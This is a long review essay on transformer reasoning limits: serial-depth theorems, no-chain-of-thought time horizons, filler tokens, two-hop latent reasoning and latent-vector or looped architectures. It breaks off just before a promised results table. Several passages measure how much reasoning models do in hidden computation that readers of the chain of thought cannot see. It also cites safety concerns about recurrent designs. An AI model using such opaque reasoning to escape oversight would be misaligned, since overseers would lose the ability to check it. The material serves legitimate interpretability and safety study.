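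Tomlinson and colleagues gave their three problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote even more. When they limited the number of tokens, accuracy fell substantially. These results fit the theory, but a model that had learned to count one item at a time, as people do on paper, would also write in proportion to the input, even if it didn't need to. The loss of accuracy under a limit is better evidence, although a model that usually reasons at length may do badly just because it has to stop early.

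A more general lower bound comes from turning the comparison with ordinary computers around. A computer can simulate a forward pass over *n* tokens in about *n*² steps. So if every algorithm for a problem needs at least *t*(*n*) steps, the chain needs on the order of

*t*(*n*) / *n*² tokens

or more, since otherwise running the transformer would itself be a faster algorithm. One consequence is that chains of polynomial length can't solve the hardest puzzles in logistics and scheduling exactly at every size, unless P = NP, which hardly any theorist expects. A recurrent network of similar size would be no better off, because a computer can simulate that too. Nothing in this bound favours a new architecture.

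### A theorem that starts at impossible lengths

Most of the limits on single passes depend on unproved conjectures. In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved one that doesn't. It concerns chains of lookups in which each answer is needed for the next question, as in "Who is the landlord of the employer of Anna's sister?" Take a transformer with *L* layers, each with *H* attention heads that work on vectors of *d* numbers at *p* bits. It can't do *L* such lookups in a row in one pass if the prompt has *n* tokens and

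*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out when this takes effect. Solving for *n* gives a minimum prompt length of

*n* = (*H* × *d* × *p*)^(2^(4*L*))

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers of 28 heads, with 128 numbers per head at 16 bits. That makes *H* × *d* × *p* = 57,344, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. Extra layers raise this threshold because *L* is in the upper exponent, but even with one layer the formula gives 57,344¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁶ tokens. No real prompt will ever be that long, so the theorem is useless for forecasting what any existing model can do, although it is valuable as mathematics.

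Kurtulush therefore used it only as a source of hypotheses and tested whether problems with more serial steps gain more from written reasoning. The tests covered three open models without hidden reasoning, Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had to answer within 32 tokens (64 for harder mathematics) in one condition and could reason in up to 2,048 tokens in the other. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), but by 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge.

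The results for the 32-billion-parameter model, by the estimated number of steps in each problem, were:

| Steps | GSM8K, short answer | GSM8K, written reasoning | MATH, short answer | MATH, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

As the number of steps grows, accuracy falls sharply without written reasoning but hardly changes with it. The 7.1% figure is from only 14 problems, with one right answer. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, which was about as large when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers.

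Serial depth can't be the whole explanation. Even on one-step problems, the model lost more than 40 points when it had to answer briefly, and a 64-layer network should be deep enough for one step. The step counts are rough, based on the number of equations or calculator operations in a solution. Writing out its reasoning also gives the model more computation of every kind, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from depth. On a set of programming problems, writing lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 28.7 points and raised the largest model's by 23.2, and Kurtulush doesn't explain the drop.

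The most useful result may be that these models complete far fewer steps in a single pass than their depth seems to allow. At five operations a layer, the largest model performs 320 serial operations in a pass, yet it mostly fails at problems with four to six steps. The theorems set an upper limit on what a single pass can do, and this model fell far below it, so direct measurements of what newer models can do unaided are a better guide to single-pass ability than any of the proofs.

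### Measuring hidden depth

Layers are an awkward unit for comparing different designs, because one layer can do any amount of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Each gate in the circuit can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a simple function to one. Adding 4,096 numbers takes a depth of 12, because each round of gates adds them in pairs and halves how many are left. Multiplying each number by its weight first raises the depth to 13.

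The opaque serial depth of a system is the longest stretch of serial computation between two points that people can interpret. A standard transformer that writes 10,000 tokens has the depth of one forward pass if those tokens count as interpretable, and the summed depth of all 10,000 passes if they don't. The measure therefore depends on a judgement about what people can interpret, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation.

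Sheffield and colleagues replace that judgement with stricter rules. Tokens count as a break in the hidden computation only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers may not add new symbols that have no established meaning, or train the model to use existing ones to encode its internal state. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break these rules, even if it makes the reasoning unreadable. So anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can calculate the depth before training starts, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow what the model writes.

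They also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and this lowers the figures considerably. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has 22 layers that attend only to nearby text, at a depth of 73 each, and four that attend to the whole text, at 79. Choosing the output token adds 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model, so figures from the two methods aren't comparable. For standard transformers with *L* layers, a residual stream of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

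depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 94 layers, 4,096 numbers and 32,768 tokens, that is 94 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 7,520. The earlier count of 470 is so much lower because it treats a whole matrix multiplication as one operation.

| Model | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 1,954 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | |
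| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | |
| Test design with 28 layers, which uses only some of its weights for each token | 4,096 | |
| Standard 94-layer model, by the formula | | about 7,520 |
| Deepest open model that reasons in text | | at most 17,000 |

The figures for named models are all upper bounds, because a shallower circuit may compute the same function. They describe how much hidden serial work a design allows, and a trained model may do little of it.

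Depth grows slowly as models get bigger. Gemma 3 27B has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest version but only 2.6 times the depth. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold a year and spend it in the usual proportions, depth grows by a factor of

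5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 per year

and doubles every three to four years. Two recent Chinese models lie above the trend. Kimi K3 replaces some of its attention with a different mechanism that has more serial steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro owes 12,200 of its depth to a repeated rescaling of just 16 numbers, which can't contain any serious reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard its high score as a flaw in their measure.

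This slow growth comes from the standard design. Feeding vectors back into the network would multiply hidden depth by the number of steps. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a looped design whose hidden depth also grows with the length of the text.

### From theorems to forecasts

If the depth of a single pass grows 1.22 times a year, a tenfold increase would take more than 11 years. A model can already get a thousandfold increase in total serial depth by writing 1,000 tokens. Lunt is right to expect little from bigger transformers if wildly superhuman work needs long chains of thought that can't be broken into written steps. But the theorems on single passes don't apply to reasoning that a model can write out in steps.

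Those theorems also don't apply to a model with tools. Suppose the Collatz procedure starts from a 1,000-digit number instead. If odd and even numbers turn up equally often, the number shrinks by a quarter every two merged steps on average, so reaching 1 takes about 16,000 merged steps. Writing out every intermediate number, at three digits per token, would take about 2.7 million tokens, or more than seven hours at 100 tokens a second. A model that can run code could write a short program that finishes in well under a second. Tools like this help only when the model can state exactly what to compute, which a scientist looking for a new idea usually can't do.

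The theorems show that transformers can solve every problem in P without tools, but they put no useful limit on the computation required. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Their method for finding a route through a network of one-way links takes about *n*² written steps for an input of *n* tokens. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that is 100 million steps, or more than 11 days at 100 tokens per second. Each token also takes more computation as the text grows, because it attends to everything before it. Ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that one long chain therefore takes more computation per token than many short ones. More chips can shorten each pass a little, but they can't run the passes of one chain at the same time.

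To make a forecast from these results, we would have to know how many written steps it takes to do research far better than the best scientists. Nobody has defined that task precisely enough to prove anything about it. If a major discovery takes a million tokens of reasoning, one model could write them in under three hours, but if it takes a single chain of 10¹⁵ tokens, the same model would need more than 300,000 years.

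## What models can do without writing anything down

The theorems put only loose limits on a single pass, and Kurtulush's small models fell far short of them. Researchers test how much thinking a model can do before the token bottleneck applies by making it answer a question without writing anything first. Whatever it gets right, it either worked out inside its layers or already knew. If models can do a lot this way, they can take large steps between written tokens, and the bottleneck limits them less. If they can do little, and the amount grows slowly, then progress depends on writing, and any limit on what writing can do also limits AI.

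### Three minutes of school mathematics

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school competitions. One asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and so on:

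7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, answered this correctly without any working, but it miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

Each prompt showed ten other problems with answers but no working, and told the model to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the number had to come next. He avoided the best-known competitions because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of those problems right however hard they were, which suggests it had memorised the answers. On his own set, its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

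Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems when answering immediately and 91% when it could first reason for up to 12,000 tokens. To turn the results into a time horizon, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American exam for strong high school students. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, which raises accuracy a little, the model immediately solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes, so that is roughly its time horizon without a chain of thought.

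The time horizon depends on which humans the model is compared with. Most adults would need much longer than an AIME qualifier to solve the same problems, so the horizon would be longer if it were based on their times. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times for the problems it was tested on. If it gave shorter estimates to problems because it could solve them easily, the relationship between human time and the model's success will look stronger than it is.

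### Forty-three benchmarks

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work in 2026 ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought). They and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools and questions related to AI safety. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

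chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the older Opus 4.5 did in Greenblatt's test, but the two tests used different questions and different people, so the similar scores don't mean that progress stopped. Ward and colleagues' times are for people with a calculator, pencil and paper.

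Their second measure uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. They ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, eight times on each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days (341 to 571). The interval is narrower than the one based on human times, but the calculation ignores uncertainty in the token counts.

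o3-mini made 1,500 sequential passes to write those 1,500 tokens. GPT-5.5 often reaches the answer in one or a few passes, so most of the serial depth that o3-mini gained by writing can't have been necessary. Some of the tokens were probably padding, and a larger model may have memorized things that a smaller one has to derive. As with the Collatz procedure, the number of steps one method takes is a poor guide to how many the problem requires.

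The human times are the weakest part of the study. Ward and colleagues used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. With only the measured times, the doubling time is a similar 349 days, but the confidence interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days. In the main analysis, only one benchmark has questions that take people longer than half an hour, so there is little data at the upper end of each curve. Some questions also test recall, and the time a person spends on those is a poor measure of how much reasoning they involve.

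Ward and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. It seems fairly safe to say that the horizon is a matter of minutes and has been growing, but the growth rate is much less certain.

### Why meaningless tokens help

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more computation. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots (filler tokens), and the models did no better than when answering directly. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported the same result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. However, they could train models to use filler on certain artificial tasks.

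Newer models can use filler without special training. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and repeats of the problem worked about as well. When the prompt mentioned filler but Greenblatt left it out, the score was 46%, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, though Greenblatt tested it only by repeating the problem.

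The benefit is small next to that of real reasoning. Filler closed about 13% of the gap between answering at once and writing up to 12,000 tokens:

(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) ≈ 0.13

Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings for models that can use the repetition well, which would turn three minutes into about four.

Filler tokens give a model more positions to work in. Suppose the question is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Without filler, the model must recall 74 and 6 and add them in the residual streams of the last few tokens. Filler lets it recall 74 at one position and 6 at another, then add them at a later position that reads both through attention. This adds no serial depth, because only higher layers can use a layer's results.

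In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found this pattern in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They applied the model's final scoring step to vectors from the middle of the network to see which tokens scored highest. The first number showed up at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

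They also tested whether the answer depends on these hidden results. They took two questions that add the same number to different facts, and replaced the key-value cache entries at one question's filler positions with the other's. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler text was the same for both questions, so the cache must have carried the results. This is direct evidence against Lunt's picture of a thinker who keeps only the word on the page.

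The largest gains came on systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Since filler adds no serial depth, the models must already have had enough layers for every problem that filler turned from wrong to right. Something other than depth, perhaps too little parallel computation, therefore made DeepSeek V3 fail about half of the problems it could solve with filler. A model that fails in a single pass has not necessarily run out of layers, though people often assume it has.

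Filler doesn't help every model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried counting from 1 to 100 with 13 models, on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Nine of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
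|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
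| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The asterisks mark models whose developers don't let outsiders supply the start of the reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may distort these models' scores. This matters most for the table's two most striking results, the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 and the jump from 23% for GPT-5.2 to almost 100% for GPT-5.5. Either OpenAI greatly improved its models' mental arithmetic between the two versions, or GPT-5.5 did some working before it answered.

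Some of the gains from filler may not come from work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no worked examples, filler helped even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The extra tokens may just have changed how the model spreads its attention. Some of the losses are also poor evidence about hidden work. With lists of animals or fruit as filler, another Qwen model scored close to zero on multiplication because it stopped giving short answers. Brauer and colleagues' cache experiment is therefore better evidence of hidden work than a higher score alone.

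### Recalling one fact to find another

A competition problem states nearly everything the solver needs. Models do much worse at what researchers call two-hop reasoning, where they have to recall one fact and use it to look up a second.

It's easy to overestimate how well models can combine facts without writing anything down. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and then recall who hosted that year. It could also answer "the United States" just because that phrase often appears near her name. The paper therefore leaves out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

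Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, and asked the same question about 242 other pairs that the models had seen only as separate facts. The models answered well when they could write down the spouse's name first, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

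The order of the layers could be one cause, but it probably isn't the only one. If a model stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up her birthplace. But if the order were random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the model should get about half of the questions right. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in lower layers than the second ones didn't help.

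The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, when told that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's real creator. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% of such questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it could recall. It answered about 20% correctly, roughly a third of that maximum.

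Balesni and colleagues suspected a mismatch in how the network represents the middle item. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, in a form that may not work as the input to another lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something very similar in an eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model had identified the middle item by the fifth layer. But if training had presented the second fact only on its own, the upper layers had never needed to look anything up and had learned only to turn a finished answer into output.

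Zhang and colleagues then made the model run the same four layers twice, so the layers that did the first lookup could also do the second. This looped version passed all their tests, including those the standard model always failed. The result supports the view that recurrence will make models more capable, but the benefit came from reusing knowledge within a pass, not from carrying extra information from one token to the next. Writing "Hay" has the same effect and takes only a token or two, so the token bottleneck does little harm in this case.

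Training data also matters. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. Small models learned single facts with about 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of questions that combined two. Adding training sentences that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new two-fact questions about those people to as much as 76%. It never raised accuracy for people whose facts had appeared only one at a time, and accuracy on three-fact questions stayed at around 1% for everyone. The models had learned connections between particular people, not a general method for combining facts.

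These models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest commercial models do better. Brauer and colleagues cite a later test by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-fact questions about the real world without writing, and 34% with filler. That is well above what Karmim's models managed, although Gemini's training text must contain many facts side by side. It is still a poor score for such a capable model, since the questions need only three lookups. Ability without writing varies widely between tasks, so a three-minute horizon is an average over tasks that the same model may do very well or very badly.

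### The gap between thinking and writing

Until GPT-4, the time horizons of models with and without a chain of thought grew at similar rates. Since then they have diverged. Ward and colleagues compare their 373 days with a doubling time of 182 days for models that may write, which comes from the research organisation METR. Over four years, the first rate multiplies a horizon by about 15 and the second by about 260:

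2^(1461/373) ≈ 15
2^(1461/182) ≈ 260

Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

METR measured software tasks and Ward and colleagues used a broad mixture of mostly short questions, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. The two rates could also in principle be the same, because the interval of 167 to 691 days includes METR's 182 days. But even the fastest-growing subject in Ward and colleagues' results had a doubling time of 246 days, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

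Sceptics like Lunt can fairly conclude that making transformers larger and training them better has improved unwritten thinking only slowly. Suppose a major discovery required a working month of thought, about 9,600 minutes, that nobody could break into written steps. Starting from three minutes, a model would need

log₂ (9,600 / 3) ≈ 11.6 doublings

or about 12 years at the current rate. This supports the premise that a single pass is limited. It counts against the premise that writing can't make up for the limit, because the gap exists only because writing has made up for so much of it. To rescue that premise, sceptics would have to find valuable kinds of work on which models improve no faster with a chain of thought than without one.

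The results fit the claim, made by those who compare models with people, that a narrow output can have a great deal of thought behind it, because one short answer from a model can take a person minutes to work out with pencil and paper. But a person can think silently for hours, while these models succeed only about half the time on problems that take a person about three minutes. At that rate, ten steps in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so a model that can't check its steps has to write much smaller ones. The comparison with people is therefore more convincing for work that divides into small written steps than for the long wordless thought that Einstein described.

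Removing the bottleneck by adding sequential steps inside the network might help a great deal, since written reasoning has helped so much. But writing may already supply most of what such a design would offer, in which case the gain would be mainly in speed and cost. The gap is consistent with both possibilities, because it measures what writing adds to a standard transformer, not what recurrence would add to a model that already writes. GPT-6 Astra could provide some evidence. If OpenAI does run Astra's layers more than once per token, as the press has reported, the model's horizon without a chain of thought should be well above the trend that ends with GPT-5.5. Ward and colleagues' tests need little computing, so this would be easy to check.

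## Whether reasoning in hidden vectors beats reasoning in text

If the token bottleneck limits models as much as Lunt believes, letting a model's conclusions return to its early layers without becoming text should bring large gains. Testing this requires building such models and comparing them with models that reason in text. Researchers have tried several designs since 2024, nearly all in small models, and most of the gains have been modest.

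### Coconut

Hao and colleagues at Meta published the best-known design, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in 2024. While reasoning, Coconut feeds the last-layer vector straight into the first layer at the next position, as if it were a word's embedding, instead of choosing a token. After a fixed number of these passes, it goes back to choosing tokens to write its answer. Kshirsagar (2026) explains the appeal in *The Weight of Silence*. A vector isn't limited to one word, so it could represent several possible next steps at once.

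Nobody knows what the right vector for a given thought would be, so there are no examples to train on. Hao and colleagues first trained a model on problems with written, step-by-step solutions. Then it had to replace the first written step with vectors and still predict the remaining steps. Next it had to replace the first two steps, and so on, until only the answer was left as text.

The experiments used GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) reproduces the scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from a chain of rules about invented categories. ProsQA adds chains that don't lead to the answer, so the model has to search for the right one. The numbers in brackets are average token counts, with each hidden thought counted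 as one token.

| Test | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut without the stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 16.5% (2) | 42.9% (25) | 34.1% (8) | 14.4% (8) |
| ProntoQA | 93.8% (3) | 98.8% (93) | 99.8% (9) | 52.4% (9) |
| ProsQA | 76.7% (8) | 77.5% (49) | 97.0% (14) | 76.1% (14) |

Reasoning in text scored higher on arithmetic. Coconut's hidden-vector reasoning brought two-thirds of the improvement that text did with a third of the tokens, so its lower score may partly reflect fewer passes through the network. On ProsQA, reasoning in text hardly helped, while Coconut solved nearly every puzzle, which is the most impressive result for hidden vectors in any of these comparisons.

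Zou and colleagues explain it by how firmly a model commits to each step. A model that learns from single worked solutions becomes very confident in its next word, so it tends to stick with the first path it picks. They prove that as this confidence grows, the model explores its options less evenly. But the proof assumes the confidence, and they accept that sampling many separate chains restores some exploration. Current reasoning models also write down an attempt, reject it and try another, which the text-trained GPT-2 never learned to do. ProsQA is therefore good evidence that vectors can beat a weak kind of written reasoning, but much weaker evidence about the kind that leading models use.

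### Whether the hidden thoughts do any work

Coconut's training changes the model's weights and also lets it reason in vectors, and either change could explain the higher scores. One way to separate the two effects is to corrupt the vectors in a trained model and see whether its answers change.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained to use five hidden thoughts. In one test they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning it had produced for a different question. Swapping written reasoning cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping hidden thoughts barely changed it, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Across the four models, swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75% of the answers, and swapping hidden thoughts changed 8 to 23%.

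Zhang, Tang and colleagues also pushed the vectors in a chosen direction to change how the models responded to harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, this worked in half of the cases when they altered the written reasoning and in 5% when they altered the hidden thoughts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the two rates were 12% and 10%. The researchers conclude that the hidden thoughts are mostly placeholders and that the models rely on superficial patterns in the questions.

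MMLU is a poor test of hidden reasoning, though. Many of its questions test knowledge, and Kurtulush found that even written reasoning adds little on such questions. The models had also learned to use hidden thoughts on ProntoQA, a very different task. A model may not use its hidden thoughts on MMLU because they don't help it answer the questions.

A chess study by Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, avoids the second problem by training and testing on the same task. Kshirsagar taught Qwen3-14B to choose moves, using 12,002 positions with written explanations, then replaced each explanation with vectors, one section at a time. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on a move's quality only if the move was legal. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% in this stage, while a version that reasoned in text reached 52% with reinforcement learning. The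 quality of the moves, judged by the chess program Stockfish, didn't improve.

The model played just as well when Kshirsagar replaced its thoughts with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed vector for every position. Removing the thoughts made it play slightly worse. Performance collapsed only when zeros replaced the thoughts: only 1% of the model's moves were legal before reinforcement learning, and 9% after it. Zeros are unlike anything the model was trained on, so the collapse probably came more from the unfamiliar input than from lost reasoning. Kshirsagar concludes that training with hidden thoughts improved the weights, and that the finished model doesn't use the thoughts.

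The study has one author and one model, and that model still made an illegal move in four positions out of ten. With only 100 test positions, its nine-point lead over the text version could easily be luck. But the experiment raises serious doubt about whether Coconut's high ProsQA score came from searching in the hidden vectors. Settling that would require a comparison with a model that went through the same training stages without any hidden thoughts.

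### How words stop small errors from growing

*13 Arguments* suggested that words might protect reasoning against small errors, and Zou and colleagues use this to explain why models did better on arithmetic when reasoning in text. If a model's internal state is slightly wrong but "7" still gets the highest score, the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have without the error. When the model reasons in vectors, the error carries over into the next step.

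They calculate how fast it grows. Let each step add random noise of average squared size *s*, and then let the network multiply any existing error by a factor *L*. After *M* steps, the expected squared error is

*s* × (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²)

With *L* = 1.1, the error reaches 211 times *s* after 20 steps. With *L* = 1 it reaches 20 times *s*, and with *L* = 0.9 it levels off at about five times *s*. The formula therefore implies that long hidden chains need a network that shrinks errors, not that they must fail.

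A network that reduces errors by shrinking every difference between vectors by 10% a step also shrinks the differences between thoughts, to 12% of their original size after 20 steps. The model could refresh its thoughts by rereading the prompt through the cache, a process the formula leaves out. It could also learn a limited set of stable states and pull every vector towards the nearest one, which would correct errors without erasing the content but would make the set of states very like a vocabulary.

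The advantage of text is also smaller than Zou and colleagues' theorem suggests. They prove that small disturbances can never change a written chain, but this is true almost by definition, because they count only disturbances too small to change the chosen token. In a real transformer, the disturbed vectors also leave keys and values in the cache, where later passes can read them. And when a disturbance is large enough to turn a 7 into an 8, writing the token turns it into a whole-digit error, although readable digits at least give the model something definite to check.

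### Running the same layers again

Looping adds depth within a single token and leaves the channel between tokens as narrow as before. Geiping and colleagues built the model that most discussions take as their example, Huginn, in 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters in only eight layers. The first two turn the input into a vector *e*. The middle four form a block *R* that runs again and again on its own output, starting from a random state:

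*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

The last two layers turn the final state into scores for the next token. Because *e* goes into the block every time, the model can't lose track of the input. With 32 loops, the depth is

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, so that a user could choose how long the model thinks about each token.

Astral Codex Ten compares looping with giving the same mathematician more time. Extra loops let the model apply its stored knowledge more times, while extra layers with their own weights also let it store more. Each loop uses computing that could have gone into writing more tokens, so past some point the model does better with fewer loops per token and more tokens.

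Where that point lies is uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay by the writer of *13 Arguments*, includes an AI-written survey of the research. According to the survey, larger looped models have used fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters (2 billion active per token). In one set of small models, performance got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a more stable version could train with 12. *Attention Latent Feedback* adds a recent example, in which Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times.

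Estimates of the benefit vary a lot. In one experiment the essay cites, running a block twice helped as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model of 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one of 10 trillion. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. That is surprising, since each loop takes about as much computing as the same number of new layers. Looping clearly saves memory. A commenter on the essay read the Loopie paper as finding a speed-up of about 30%, all of it from better use of memory. A saving of this size is useful, but it is much too small to suggest that shallow passes held models back.

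### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut gives up text while it reasons. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer keeps the text and adds a second channel beside it. The model draws each token as usual. It then mixes the token's embedding *e* with the last-layer vector *h* from the position before:

next input = (*W*₁*h*) × σ(*W*₂*e*)

Training sets the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is done number by number. The vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through. A conclusion from the last layer can now return to the first without being put into words.

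Training is harder because each input depends on the previous output. Exact training on texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Wang and colleagues used, would need 8,192 sequential passes, so they approximate it with up to three. The first pass processes the whole text in parallel, as usual. The second shifts each last-layer vector from the first pass one position to the right, mixes it with the token there, and processes the whole text again. The third, if used, does the same with the second pass's vectors.

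When Wang and colleagues trained with only one-pass and two-pass batches, the feedback became unstable as soon as it ran for more passes than in training. Using three passes in just 3% of batches fixed this, and the model then stayed stable through 1,000 passes. They don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives the results of their strongest version after further training to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and a model solves a problem if any of its three attempts works.

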